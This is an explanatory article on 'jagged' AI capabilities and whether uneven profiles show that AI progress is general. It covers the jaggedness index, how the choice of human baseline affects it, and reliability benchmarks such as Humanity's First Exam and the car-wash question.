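# Jagged AI capabilities and the question of whether AI progress is general

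## What jagged capabilities are and the argument they are used in

An AI system has jagged capabilities when it does very well at some tasks that people find hard and fails at others that people find easy. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the strongest school pupils in the world. A few months later Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told various chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The answer, The Indian Express reported, was to walk, which would have left the car at home. (Models also split over a car-wash version of the question in Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, an open poll.)

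Few people dispute that this unevenness exists, but there is disagreement about what follows from it. Some writers conclude that AI lacks the kind of generality that would set it apart from earlier technologies, and that the history of those technologies is therefore a fair guide to how AI will advance. Others think that a system can be both jagged and general.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Most current ones are large language models, which learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text and then go through further training. A benchmark is a set of test items that measure one capability, such as school mathematics or reading comprehension. A metric is any single quantity that people track over time, such as the top speed of aircraft or the best score on a benchmark.

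### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

People noticed that AI capabilities were uneven before anyone called them jagged. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox and often state it as a law that what is hard for humans is easy for machines, and vice versa.

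*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay that treats AI as a "normal technology", objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, but AI researchers find neither group interesting. Without those two groups, the remaining tasks will show a strong negative relation between human difficulty and machine difficulty, whether or not tasks in general do. The same worry applies to the car question, which spread because the answer was absurd. People don't share the questions about errands that a chatbot gets right, so such examples prove that odd failures exist but are a poor guide to how common they are.

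The word "jagged" came into use with a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, who ran a field experiment with knowledge workers. They described a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI did some tasks easily while others that seemed about as difficult were beyond it. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers at OpenAI, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a post. According to *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list on the expression's origin, Mollick pointed Karpathy to the earlier paper within minutes, and Karpathy replied that he might have come across it.

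The examples in Karpathy's *Jagged Intelligence* are dated. Leading models of the time could solve complex math problems but get wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. ChatGPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier", which has three. Models could tell apart thousands of species of dogs or flowers but could not see whether two circles overlapped. The post's comparison with people still matters. Karpathy wrote that many human abilities are "highly correlated and improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood", though he gave no data for this. Two years later, in a Yale Review piece also titled *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar contrast. She wrote that a person's skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things, but that this is not true of AI.

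Karpathy called the failures "not fundamental issues" and expected more work at every stage of development to deal with them, especially work on "cognitive self-knowledge", roughly a model's grasp of what it does and does not know. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, took the opposite view. Mitchell quotes him as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he considered very fundamental.

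People are also better at some things than others, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines jaggedness against a human baseline. Under this definition, a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as a typical group of people counts as smooth, and a model is jagged only to the extent that its pattern differs from theirs. The car question strikes people as a sign of jaggedness because anyone who could solve Olympiad problems would also know to bring the car.

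### The argument in four steps

Different writers supply the pieces of the argument from jaggedness. Put together, they run as follows.

1. Earlier technologies advanced along particular metrics, mostly in small steps and now and then in a jump. Large jumps were rare.
2. People who expect AI to break with this record appeal to its generality: one advance in general intelligence would raise performance on a great many metrics at once.
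3. The jagged profiles of real models show that AI is not general in that sense. It is a collection of separate skills.
4. So AI is in the same position as earlier technologies, and the record of single metrics applies to it. Forecasters should extend the trend for each skill and treat a large jump in any of them as unlikely.

The first step draws on work by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which AI Impacts first published in 2018, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some metric well above what past progress would suggest, and measures its size by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. Computer chess, for example, made a bit over five years' worth of progress in a single jump in 2007. The page concludes that large discontinuities are extremely rare across all technologies.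 AI Impacts had seen no argument that gave good reason to expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with something like the breadth of human ability) to be different, though it considered the question open. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). He thought it unlikely that one small system would suddenly improve itself past everyone else, because innovation rarely comes in lumps that big.

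The record consists of single metrics partly because of how it was compiled. For each technology, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) picked one or a few quantities with usable historical data, and it deliberately looked where jumps seemed likely. Each technology also had other metrics, and they did not all move together. Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in explosive power per unit of weight, but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. Past technologies were therefore uneven too, and a defender of the argument can count this in its favour, on the grounds that unevenness is normal for a technology.

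Discontinuities are rare, but AI might be an exception. The reason that bears most directly on generality is that intelligence may be conceptually simple, perhaps a single algorithm, in which case finding it might improve many abilities at once. AI Impacts replied that society has invented many simple things before, and discontinuities are still rare. The same page considered the claim that AlphaZero, a program that learned several board games with one system, was a discontinuity in the number of games a single system could play. That metric measures breadth directly, but AI Impacts had not checked whether anyone had been trying to improve it.

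Even if every step of the argument holds, it does not rule out a break, because generality is only one reason to expect one. AI that speeds up AI research might set off a feedback loop, with each improvement making the next one come faster. That loop could begin once systems reach human level at AI development, well before they do so in general, so a jagged model whose strongest skill was AI research would be enough. AI Impacts doubted this scenario too, since feedback loops are common and very few run fast enough and far enough to dominate. That is a separate objection, and the failures with cars and circles do not strengthen it.

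Some people even use unevenness to argue *for* sudden change. A machine can replace a person at a job only when it is good enough at every ability the job requires, and by then it will be far above human level at some of them. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for every road, they may be much better than people at noticing cyclists, so cyclists' safety might improve abruptly when the cars become common. AI Impacts replies that this should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, so if large discontinuities are rare, it cannot cause them often. People can also use some, but not all, of a machine's strengths before it is ready to replace them, as drivers already do with computer navigation.

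François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs benchmarks, states the third step most plainly. He told The Indian Express in 2026 that AI does not have general intelligence: "What it has is a lot of different skills." Mollick drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same unevenness. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, he granted that one could also call calculators superhuman at some things and useless at others. But he thought AI was different because it already performs a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it to do. He proposed the name "Jagged AGI".

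### Uneven levels and uneven progress

Chollet and Mollick can both be right about the failures, because "uneven" can mean two things. A model has uneven levels when it is much better at some tasks than at others at a given time. Progress is uneven when some skills improve from one model to the next while others do not. Some invented scores out of 100 show how much the two can differ.

| | Mathematics | Coding | Visual puzzles |
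|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Newer model, case A | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| Newer model, case B | 90 | 40 | 10 |

In both cases the newer model is jagged, and anyone who tested only that model could find embarrassing failures. In case A, every skill rose by 30 points, so the developers' changes improved all of them at once, which is how a general technology behaves according to the second step of the argument. In case B, only mathematics improved.

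The argument depends on case B. The exemption in the second step depends on gains arriving together across many metrics, so only evidence that they arrive separately counts against it. Most of the familiar examples (the car, the r's in "barrier", the overlapping circles) show levels at one moment, so they fit case A as well as case B. Karpathy's examples concern only levels, but his sentence about people mixes levels with change, since "highly correlated" can describe levels at one moment and "improve linearly all together" describes change.

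Mitchell comes closer to what the argument requires when she writes that AI's unhumanlike failures have not gone away as the systems have progressed. Progress would be uneven if a weak skill stayed the same while others improved. But a kind of failure can persist even as each new model commits it less often, in which case the weak skill is improving too. Telling these cases apart requires running the same tests on successive models and comparing the gains.

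Pass-or-fail tests can make a shared advance look like several separate ones. AI Impacts notes that boats may improve steadily for centuries and still reach the next island for the first time on one particular day. Similarly, if several abilities improve together but have different distances to go before their first success, the successes will come one at a time, and an observer who counts only successes will miss the shared improvement.

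### Two questions and four combinations of answers

This raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether gains in different skills come together or separately, and the second is whether the unevenness will last. The answer to the first determines whether the third step of the argument holds at all, while the answer to the second mainly determines how long it matters. Gains can come together without being equal, and if weak skills gain more than strong ones with each new model, the unevenness shrinks.

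| | The unevenness fades | The unevenness lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Gains come together | All skills rise, and the weak ones catch up | All skills rise, and the gaps between them stay |
| Gains come separately | Developers close the gaps one after another | Some skills race ahead while others barely move for years |

In the 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner cites a chart by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner as the purest example of the expectation that the unevenness will go away. The chart compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high school student, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. This view belongs in the top left cell. If it is correct, the examples of jaggedness come from a passing stage, and the argument fails.

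The argument also fails in the top right cell, even though all of its examples are true there. *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* describes a sketch by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which human ability is a circle and AI is an irregular blob inside it. As models improve, the blob grows and its spikes extend past the circle. The blob can stay irregular for as long as it grows. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* jokes that AI will soon be superhuman at group theory and only moderately good at ordering pizza. It objects to drawing intelligence as a single line, and says the objection would hold even if AI came to surpass people broadly. Someone can share that view and still expect a single advance to improve a hundred metrics.

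Karpathy's confidence that more work will remove the failures fits the bottom left cell, though he did not say whether the fixes would come one at a time. Some gaps have closed at different times before. Computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012. Mollick writes in *The Shape of AI* that hard mathematics was famously outside AI's abilities until recently. If the remaining gaps also close separately, the record of single metrics would be a good guide for a while and a worse one as fewer gaps remained.

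The argument is strongest in the bottom right cell. Toner gives several reasons why the unevenness might persist. Developers can check answers in mathematics or code automatically and train on the results, but nobody knows how to do this for business strategy. Users can paste a code base into a model, but the knowledge Toner's colleague uses to manage grants at Georgetown University is scattered across clumsy web portals, outdated guidance and personal contacts. Some settings contain adversaries who try to make the system fail, and some work is physical. Toner wants people to pay more attention to the order in which capabilities arrive and the time between them, which makes sense only if they arrive at different times. But she says lasting jaggedness is consistent with AI that is very disruptive in the short run and surpasses people at most or all things in the long run.

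## How to define and measure an uneven profile

### Three meanings of "general"

A capability profile lists one model's scores on different tasks at a single point in time. Whether a profile is evidence that a model is general depends on what "general" means, and writers on AI use the word in at least three senses.

"General" capability can mean three things. One is a high capability floor, meaning that the model is at least decent even at its weakest skill. Another is an even profile, meaning that the model performs at about the same level on every skill, even if that level is low. The third is a general factor, a single quantity that statistically accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman found such a factor in people, since those who do well on one mental test usually do well on others.

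Each of these can occur without the other two, as this invented example shows. Three companies have each built three models. The first number in each cell is the percentage of people the model beats at mathematics, and the second is the percentage it beats at visual puzzles.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 and 95 | 40 and 10 | 50 and 5 |
| Model 2 | 70 and 85 | 30 and 15 | 70 and 15 |
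| Model 3 | 90 and 60 | 20 and 20 | 95 and 30 |

Company A's Model 3 beats more than half of people at both skills, so its floor is high. Its profile is uneven, though, and the company's models get worse at puzzles as they get better at mathematics, so no common factor lifts both. Company B's Model 3 has a perfectly even profile, but it is bad at both skills, and again one skill falls as the other rises. Company C's Model 3 is very uneven and has a low floor, but both skills improve from each model to the next, as they would if one underlying ability drove them. (A real search for a factor would need many more models and tests.)

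The third step of the argument from jaggedness infers separate skills from uneven profiles. This inference fails for Company C, whose models all have uneven profiles but improve across tasks together. The opposite inference is safer, because if every model in a group had a perfectly even profile and some models were better than others, their scores on all tasks would have to rise and fall together.

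A general factor also differs from the other two because it describes a group. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) point out that Spearman's factor describes a population of test takers and does not measure how general any one of them is. They gave 23 maze puzzles to 496 people and found that no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation in results. Some individuals were still very general, meaning that they solved nearly all the mazes up to some difficulty and few harder ones. AI models have no natural population, so anyone looking for a general factor in them must first decide which models to include.

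Researchers who try to define AGI mostly focus on the minimum level of ability a system must reach across tasks. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI systems on ten mental faculties, including perception, memory and social cognition, and ranking each result against people's. They expect a system that falls below the median person on even one faculty to struggle in at least some real situations. Morris and colleagues likewise treat AGI as a minimum level of general capability, with greater ability in some areas.

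However, the floor depends only on the worst skill. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides human-level ability into ten domains worth 10 points each, and gives GPT-4 a total of 27 and GPT-5 a total of 57. Both models score zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. In two years, the total more than doubled while the floor stayed at zero. The total can also mislead, because a model could score 90 and still be unable to remember anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole profile.

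Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a middle way with a family of averages:

average = (mean of each score raised to the power p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and strong skills fully make up for weak ones. As p falls, weak scores count for more, and in the limit only the weakest counts. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (a slightly different starting figure) to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. These scores are less exact than they look, because when p is zero or below, a single zero makes the whole average zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5's result depends partly on the size of that number.

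### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues propose a measure of evenness that ignores the overall level. They calculate it as follows.

1. For each task, subtract the average human score from the model's score, then divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. The result is a z-score. A z-score of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person.
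2. Choose a limit, such as 3, and clip any z-score beyond it, so that 8 becomes 3 and −8 becomes −3. Otherwise, one vastly superhuman skill could swamp all the others.
3. Take the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across tasks. This is the jaggedness index.
4. To see how jaggedness has changed, subtract the previous model's index from the new one's. A negative result means that the new model is smoother.

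In symbols, with N tasks, clipped z-scores z and their mean m, step 3 is

J = √[ (1/N) × the sum of (z − m)² ]

Morris and colleagues apply this to two generations of Google's Gemini models. The mathematics task is AIME 2025, a 15-question contest for American school students who did well in an earlier round. The visual task is ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The human average is 6.24 out of 15 on AIME (standard deviation 3.5) and 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 (standard deviation 22.8 points).

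| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIME score out of 15 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Mathematics z-score | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 41% | 75% |
| Visual reasoning z-score | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. It is 1.50 for the older model and 0.91 for the newer one, a change of −0.60 before rounding. Both skills improved, but the weaker one, visual reasoning, gained about 1.5 standard deviations while mathematics gained only 0.3, which narrowed the gap between them.

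Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method. They do not endorse the two benchmarks, and they leave measuring the jaggedness of real models to later research. Two tasks cannot represent everything that Gemini does, so the −0.60 is not an estimate of how quickly Google's models are becoming smoother. (Trends over many models are a separate matter.)

The index is zero for any model that is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them on every task. Company B's Model 3, which beats 20% of people at both skills, would score zero. Strengths and weaknesses do not cancel out. The index reaches its maximum, which equals the clipping limit, when half the z-scores are at the upper limit and half are at the lower limit.

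A fall in the index doesn't show whether skills improved together. Suppose a model has z-scores of 2 in mathematics and −1 in visual reasoning, which gives an index of 1.5. The index falls to 1.0 if its successor scores 2 and 0, with only visual reasoning improving, or if it scores 2.5 and 0.5, with both skills improving. The index therefore helps answer whether the unevenness will last, but the separate scores are needed to tell whether gains arrive together.

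The tests also have ceilings. A perfect 15 on AIME is only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 is only 1.57 above it. A model with perfect scores on both would still have a jaggedness index of 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored so high in mathematics that a later model could gain at most about half a standard deviation there, compared with more than two and a half in visual reasoning. Some of the measured smoothing may come from the lack of harder questions on the tests.

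### How the tasks and the human baseline change the answer

The index gives every task equal weight, so an evaluator can change it by choosing different tasks. If someone tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on eleven tasks much like AIME and one like ARC-AGI-1, with the same z-scores as before, the index would drop from 1.50 to 0.83 even though the model had not changed.

Morris and colleagues describe three ways to choose what to test. Evaluators can test mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, which psychologists have already sorted into ten to twenty broad categories, but nobody has shown that these predict how well an AI does practical work. They can test practical skills, which mean more to users, but one American list has 232 work activities and a European one has about 14,000 skills. Or they can test the tasks people use AI for, which change as the economy does. Researchers can also divide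 a single skill into parts. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) compares models' creativity on general and scientific tasks and across branches of science, and notes that the systematic study of jaggedness is at an early stage.

Grouping the same answers differently can change which of two agents looks more general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues imagine two agents that each get 15 of 24 questions right, on six tasks with four questions each. The first agent gets something right on every task, while the second fails two tasks completely, so the first looks more general. But when the questions are grouped by subject, the second looks more general, because the first misses every question in one subject, including the easy ones, while the second's mistakes are on the hard questions.

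Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call an agent perfectly general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none above it. They applied this definition to 48 people and 12 computer programs that attempted puzzles in which the solver continues a series of letters. Two of the programs relied on arithmetic progressions and solved some difficult series, but failed on simple series that followed other patterns. Most people were more general than these two programs.

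The human baseline matters as much as the tasks. In the Gemini example, the AIME average comes from students who had already done well in a mathematics contest, whom Morris and colleagues call experts. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) measured the ARC-AGI-1 average in *H-ARC* by paying people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to try the puzzles. So the example compares Gemini with mathematically gifted teenagers on one task and with online workers on the other.

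If the mathematics baseline were ordinary adults, both Gemini models would look much more jagged. Suppose, for illustration, that adults would average 1 out of 15 on AIME with a standard deviation of 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score would be 6.1, which would be capped at 3, and its index would rise from 1.50 to 2.01. Gemini 3 Pro's index would rise from 0.91 to 1.26.

LeGris and colleagues gave people three attempts at each puzzle and recorded how many had succeeded after each attempt. The index also depends on which of these figures is used.

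| Attempts allowed to people | Human average on ARC-AGI-1 | Index, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Index, Gemini 3 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 47.8% | 1.14 | 0.56 | −0.58 |
| Two | 60.2% | 1.41 | 0.83 | −0.58 |
| Three | 64.2% | 1.50 | 0.91 | −0.60 |

The indexes vary a lot, but the change in the index from one model to another hardly varies. When two models are measured against the same human average, that average cancels out of the difference between their indexes, at least as long as the same skill remains the stronger one. Comparisons over time are therefore more reliable than statements about how jagged a single model is.

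The standard deviation doesn't cancel, and the example uses the wrong one. The formula requires the spread of scores across people, but the 22.8 points that Morris and colleagues take from LeGris and colleagues is the spread across puzzles, which ranged from ones almost nobody solved to ones nearly everyone solved. So, contrary to the example, a z-score of −1.02 does not place Gemini 2.5 Pro in the bottom 16% of people. The spread across people could well be wider, since about a third of participants solved every puzzle they tried and a sixth solved none, though some of that is luck because each person received only five puzzles. If the true figure were 35 points, the indexes would be 1.33 and 0.99, and the change would shrink from −0.60 to −0.34.

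Other researchers use different baselines. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and reporting the percentage it outperforms. Hendrycks and colleagues compare models with a well-educated adult who has mastered every domain, and they cap each domain's score at 10 points. A model far better than any human at mathematics therefore gets the same mathematics score as one that matches a skilled person, so the scale doesn't show unevenness above human level.

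Evaluators also have to decide whether the model may use tools. The index of Morris and colleagues compares an unaided model with unaided people. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, though they admit that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that tools hide weaknesses, as when web search makes up for a model's unreliable recall of facts.

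All these measures compare models with people, whose abilities are also uneven. The index compares the model with the human average on each task separately, which removes any unevenness in that average. But an individual's abilities differ from the average by more on some tasks than on others, so most people would also have a jaggedness index above zero.

A model's jaggedness index is hard to interpret without the indexes of individual people on the same tasks, which someone would need to measure and report. Simplifying assumptions allow a rough comparison. If people's scores on two tasks follow a bell curve and are unrelated, their average index is 0.56. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, so that people who are good at one task tend to be fairly good at the other, the average is 0.40. Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91 would be above average but within the human range, since about one person in five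 would be at least that uneven in the first case and about one in fifteen in the second. If Karpathy is right that human abilities are highly correlated, people's indexes are low, and a given index for a model is more unusual by comparison.

### How a single ability can produce a jagged profile

A model can have a jagged profile even if it has only one ability. Suppose that its chance of success on a task depends only on how its ability compares with the task's difficulty for machines:

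chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%, and it approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty. Test designers use formulas like this in item response theory, an approach Burnell and colleagues suggest for AI profiles. Suppose the difficulty for machines is −1 for routine arithmetic, 1 for Olympiad mathematics and 3 for reading a clock face.

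| One shared ability | Routine arithmetic | Olympiad mathematics | Clock reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 98% | 88% |

The model with an ability of 1 solves half of its Olympiad problems but can hardly read a clock. This looks absurd to people, who find reading a clock far easier. The model has one ability, not separate skills for mathematics and clocks, and tasks rank differently in difficulty for it than for people. Any improvement to that ability raises all three scores.

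Suppose instead that the model has three separate abilities, one for each task, and that all three happen to be at 1. The developers then work only on Olympiad mathematics.

| Separate abilities | Routine arithmetic | Olympiad mathematics | Clock reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three at 1 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Olympiad ability raised to 3 | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| Olympiad ability raised to 5 | 88% | 98% | 12% |

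The two tables give the same scores for the first model and differ only for the later ones. The first model's mistakes about clocks therefore cannot show whether it has one ability or three.

Some real profiles resemble the one-ability table. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight capabilities for several AI systems and found that their profiles had broadly the same shape but different overall levels. Language and memory for facts were among the strongest capabilities in nearly every system, and planning and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. One shared ability would produce this pattern, but so would separate abilities if all the developers trained their models on similar material and improved the same skills. It would take more data to settle whether scores on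 many benchmarks fit one factor.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fits curves like these to real benchmark scores. Its Epoch Capabilities Index places models on one scale of general capability and estimates each benchmark's difficulty from how models score on it. Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for areas such as mathematics. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 is better at mathematics, relative to other models, than its other results would suggest. If every model were terrible at reading clocks, the method would treat clock reading as a difficult benchmark and no model would stand out as weak at it, although the same models would look jagged on an index that compared them with people.

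Percentages can also hide how a profile is changing. In the one-ability table, each step raises ability by 2 on every task. Yet in the second step, arithmetic gains less than 2 percentage points, Olympiad mathematics gains 10 and clock reading gains 38. An observer might conclude that arithmetic had stalled and that the developers had fixed clock reading, when ability had risen equally on all three tasks. Converting each percentage into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, avoids this because every task then gains exactly 2 at each step.

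Percentage scores also bunch together near their limit of 100 as a model improves, which makes its profile look smoother. In the table, the gap between arithmetic and clock reading shrinks from 76 points to 48 and then to 12, while the gap in log-odds stays at 4. Epoch AI warns that scores near 0% or 100% are a poor guide to which of two models is more capable, and the same is true when comparing two skills in one model. At an ability of 5, the model gets about one sum in 400 wrong and about one clock in eight. It would get ten sums in a row right about 98% of the time, but ten clocks in a row only 28%.

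## Tests of frontier models on tasks people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find simple. The team, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, built the benchmark to measure the difference between being able to do a task and doing it reliably. Most benchmarks report how many questions a model gets right, but not whether it would get the same ones right again. For example, a model that reads seven clocks out of eight correctly can read clocks, but it isn't reliable enough to read a hundred of them unsupervised.

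### How Humanity's First Exam works

The team started with popular posts on X and Reddit that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They added failures from other public lists and questions from elementary reasoning exams, then sorted the resulting 500 trial questions into 23 basic skills, such as simple sums, following strict formatting instructions, and everyday physics like gravity. The team then wrote new questions for each skill so that they would not be in the models' training data.

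Every new question, which Kelly and colleagues call a seed, had to meet three requirements:

- It tested a single skill, so that a wrong answer would point to a cause.
- It was easy to explain, people could solve it without expertise, and a frontier model's failure on it would look absurd.
- At least one of five models on a panel got it wrong at least once in four tries. The panel consisted of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

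In May and June 2026 this process produced 321 seeds. The finished benchmark has 136 families of questions covering 20 of the skills. Each family consists of four closely related questions developed from one seed. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The models answer in a single turn, so the results reflect the model and not any software around it.

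Kelly and colleagues use several scores, which differ in how much consistency they demand:

- pass@1 is the share of questions a model gets right on a single try.
- pass@4 is the share it gets right at least once in four tries.
- pass^4 is the share it gets right in all four tries.
- Family pass@4 and family pass^4 apply the same two standards across a family of related questions. A model needs only one success in the family for the former. For the latter it has to succeed every time, and so has to cope with small changes to the task as well as repeats of it.

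| | Top five models |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | 96% to 98% |
| Family pass@4 | 100% |
| Family pass^4 | 85.8% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

The gap between the two family scores was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent of the 18 models and 80.1 points for the least consistent.

### Lapses and missing skills

Much of the drop from about 97% to about 86% follows from arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of being right four times in a row is 0.97⁴, or about 89%, and longer runs of correct answers are much less likely.

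| Right on a single try | 4 in a row | 20 in a row | 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 12% | nearly 0% |
| 97% | 89% | 54% | 5% |
| 99% | 96% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% | 90% |

A model that gets 97% of easy steps right would fail almost half the time at a job made up of 20 such steps, even though it can do every step.

The same arithmetic fits the least consistent of the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues highlight. Its family pass^4 was only 18.6%, although it succeeded at least once in nearly every family. A model that was right on two tries out of three would get four in a row right about 20% of the time and at least one of four right about 99% of the time.

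The scores also help show why a model makes mistakes. A model that gets 3% of its answers wrong might lack the skill for 3% of the families and be perfect at the rest, or it might have every skill and slip at random on 3% of its tries. These two hypothetical models would get the same score on a single try but different scores on the other measures.

| | Single try | At least one success in four | Success in all four |
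|---|---|---|---|
| Missing skills | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Random lapses | 97% | nearly 100% | 89% |
| Top five real models | 96% to 98% | 100% | 86% on average |

The real models look much more like the one with random lapses. A model that lacked a skill altogether would have failed some family every time, and none of the top five did. Many of the remaining mistakes are therefore lapses in a skill the model has.

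The weak point in this inference is that the four questions in a family are not identical. A model might be able to count mugs except when two of them overlap, and fail that variation every time. If it had one such blind spot in 12% of the families, it would still be right on 97% of its tries, succeed at least once in every family, and get all four variations right in 88% of them. Random lapses would produce almost the same figures. Separating the two explanations requires asking a model the same question repeatedly to see whether it always fails. Even if it does, being unable to count overlapping mugs is a much smaller gap than being unable to count.

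One success in four tries is also not strong evidence by itself, because someone guessing blindly among four options will be right at least once in four tries 68% of the time. The top models' perfect family pass@4 is meaningful mainly because they are also right 97% of the time on a single try, which guessing could not achieve.

The third step of the argument from jaggedness treats an absurd mistake as evidence that the model lacks a skill, and therefore that skills are separate. An occasional lapse is weaker evidence for this. A model that miscounts mugs once in thirty tries and ignores a formatting instruction equally often might make both mistakes for the same reason, such as not checking its answers. One improvement would then reduce both. The scores do not show whether the lapses share a cause, but anyone who counts them as missing skills will think the models have many more separate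 gaps than they do.

### What the choice of questions can and cannot show

Humanity's First Exam uses a question as a seed only if at least one model on its panel has failed it. Like the failures that people share online, the benchmark therefore shows that models fail some easy questions, but not how common such failures are. If one in five easy questions met this condition, the designers would need to write about 1,600 to get 321 seeds. If only one in a hundred did, they would need to write about 32,000. The finished benchmarks might look much the same, so readers would need to know how many questions the designers discarded to tell the two cases apart.

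The requirement was also easy to meet by chance. Five models with four tries each give 20 answers, and one wrong answer was enough for a question to qualify. If every model had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one mistake in the 20 answers. A question that only the small Flash-Lite model got wrong also qualified. This is how the best models can score 97% on the test even though each question had been failed by at least one model.

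The selection probably makes models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general, because the designers discarded the questions that all five models got right every time. It also favours mistakes that seem ridiculous. Slightly poor advice about which bus to take would not have been used as a seed, though it might matter more to a user than a mistake about the letters in a neon sign.

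These questions also go out of date. Google's benchmark announcement, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, reports "significant progress" by frontier models over the previous six months. It also invites the public to enter a competition, open until 15 December, by submitting everyday questions that current models still get wrong. This keeps the benchmark useful to developers, but if the designers keep replacing questions that models have learned to answer with ones they have not, scores could stay flat for years while the models improve. Similarly, people on social media look for new failures once models stop making the old mistakes.

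### The car question

The car-wash version of the car question spread in February 2026 after a post in which all four chatbots tested advised walking to a car wash 50 metres away. Later that month, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 42 of them said to walk on a single run.

Wunderlich then ran the question ten more times on each model. Five models were right every time, 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right. Perplexity's Sonar had passed the first run with the argument that driving is greener because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it gave the same argument but recommended walking every time.

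Many people also get the question wrong. Of 10,000 people given the same choice as two buttons, 71.5% correctly chose to drive. Some of the others may have clicked without thinking, but it would be wrong to assume a human score of 100%.

The 15 inconsistent models were evidently capable of the right answer. A model can also fail a question every time despite having the knowledge to answer it, so the 33 others did not necessarily lack common sense. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, and then recommended walking. Models averaged 40% on similar questions in *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers from March. *BrainBench* likewise attributes the errors to a failure to apply knowledge that the models have.

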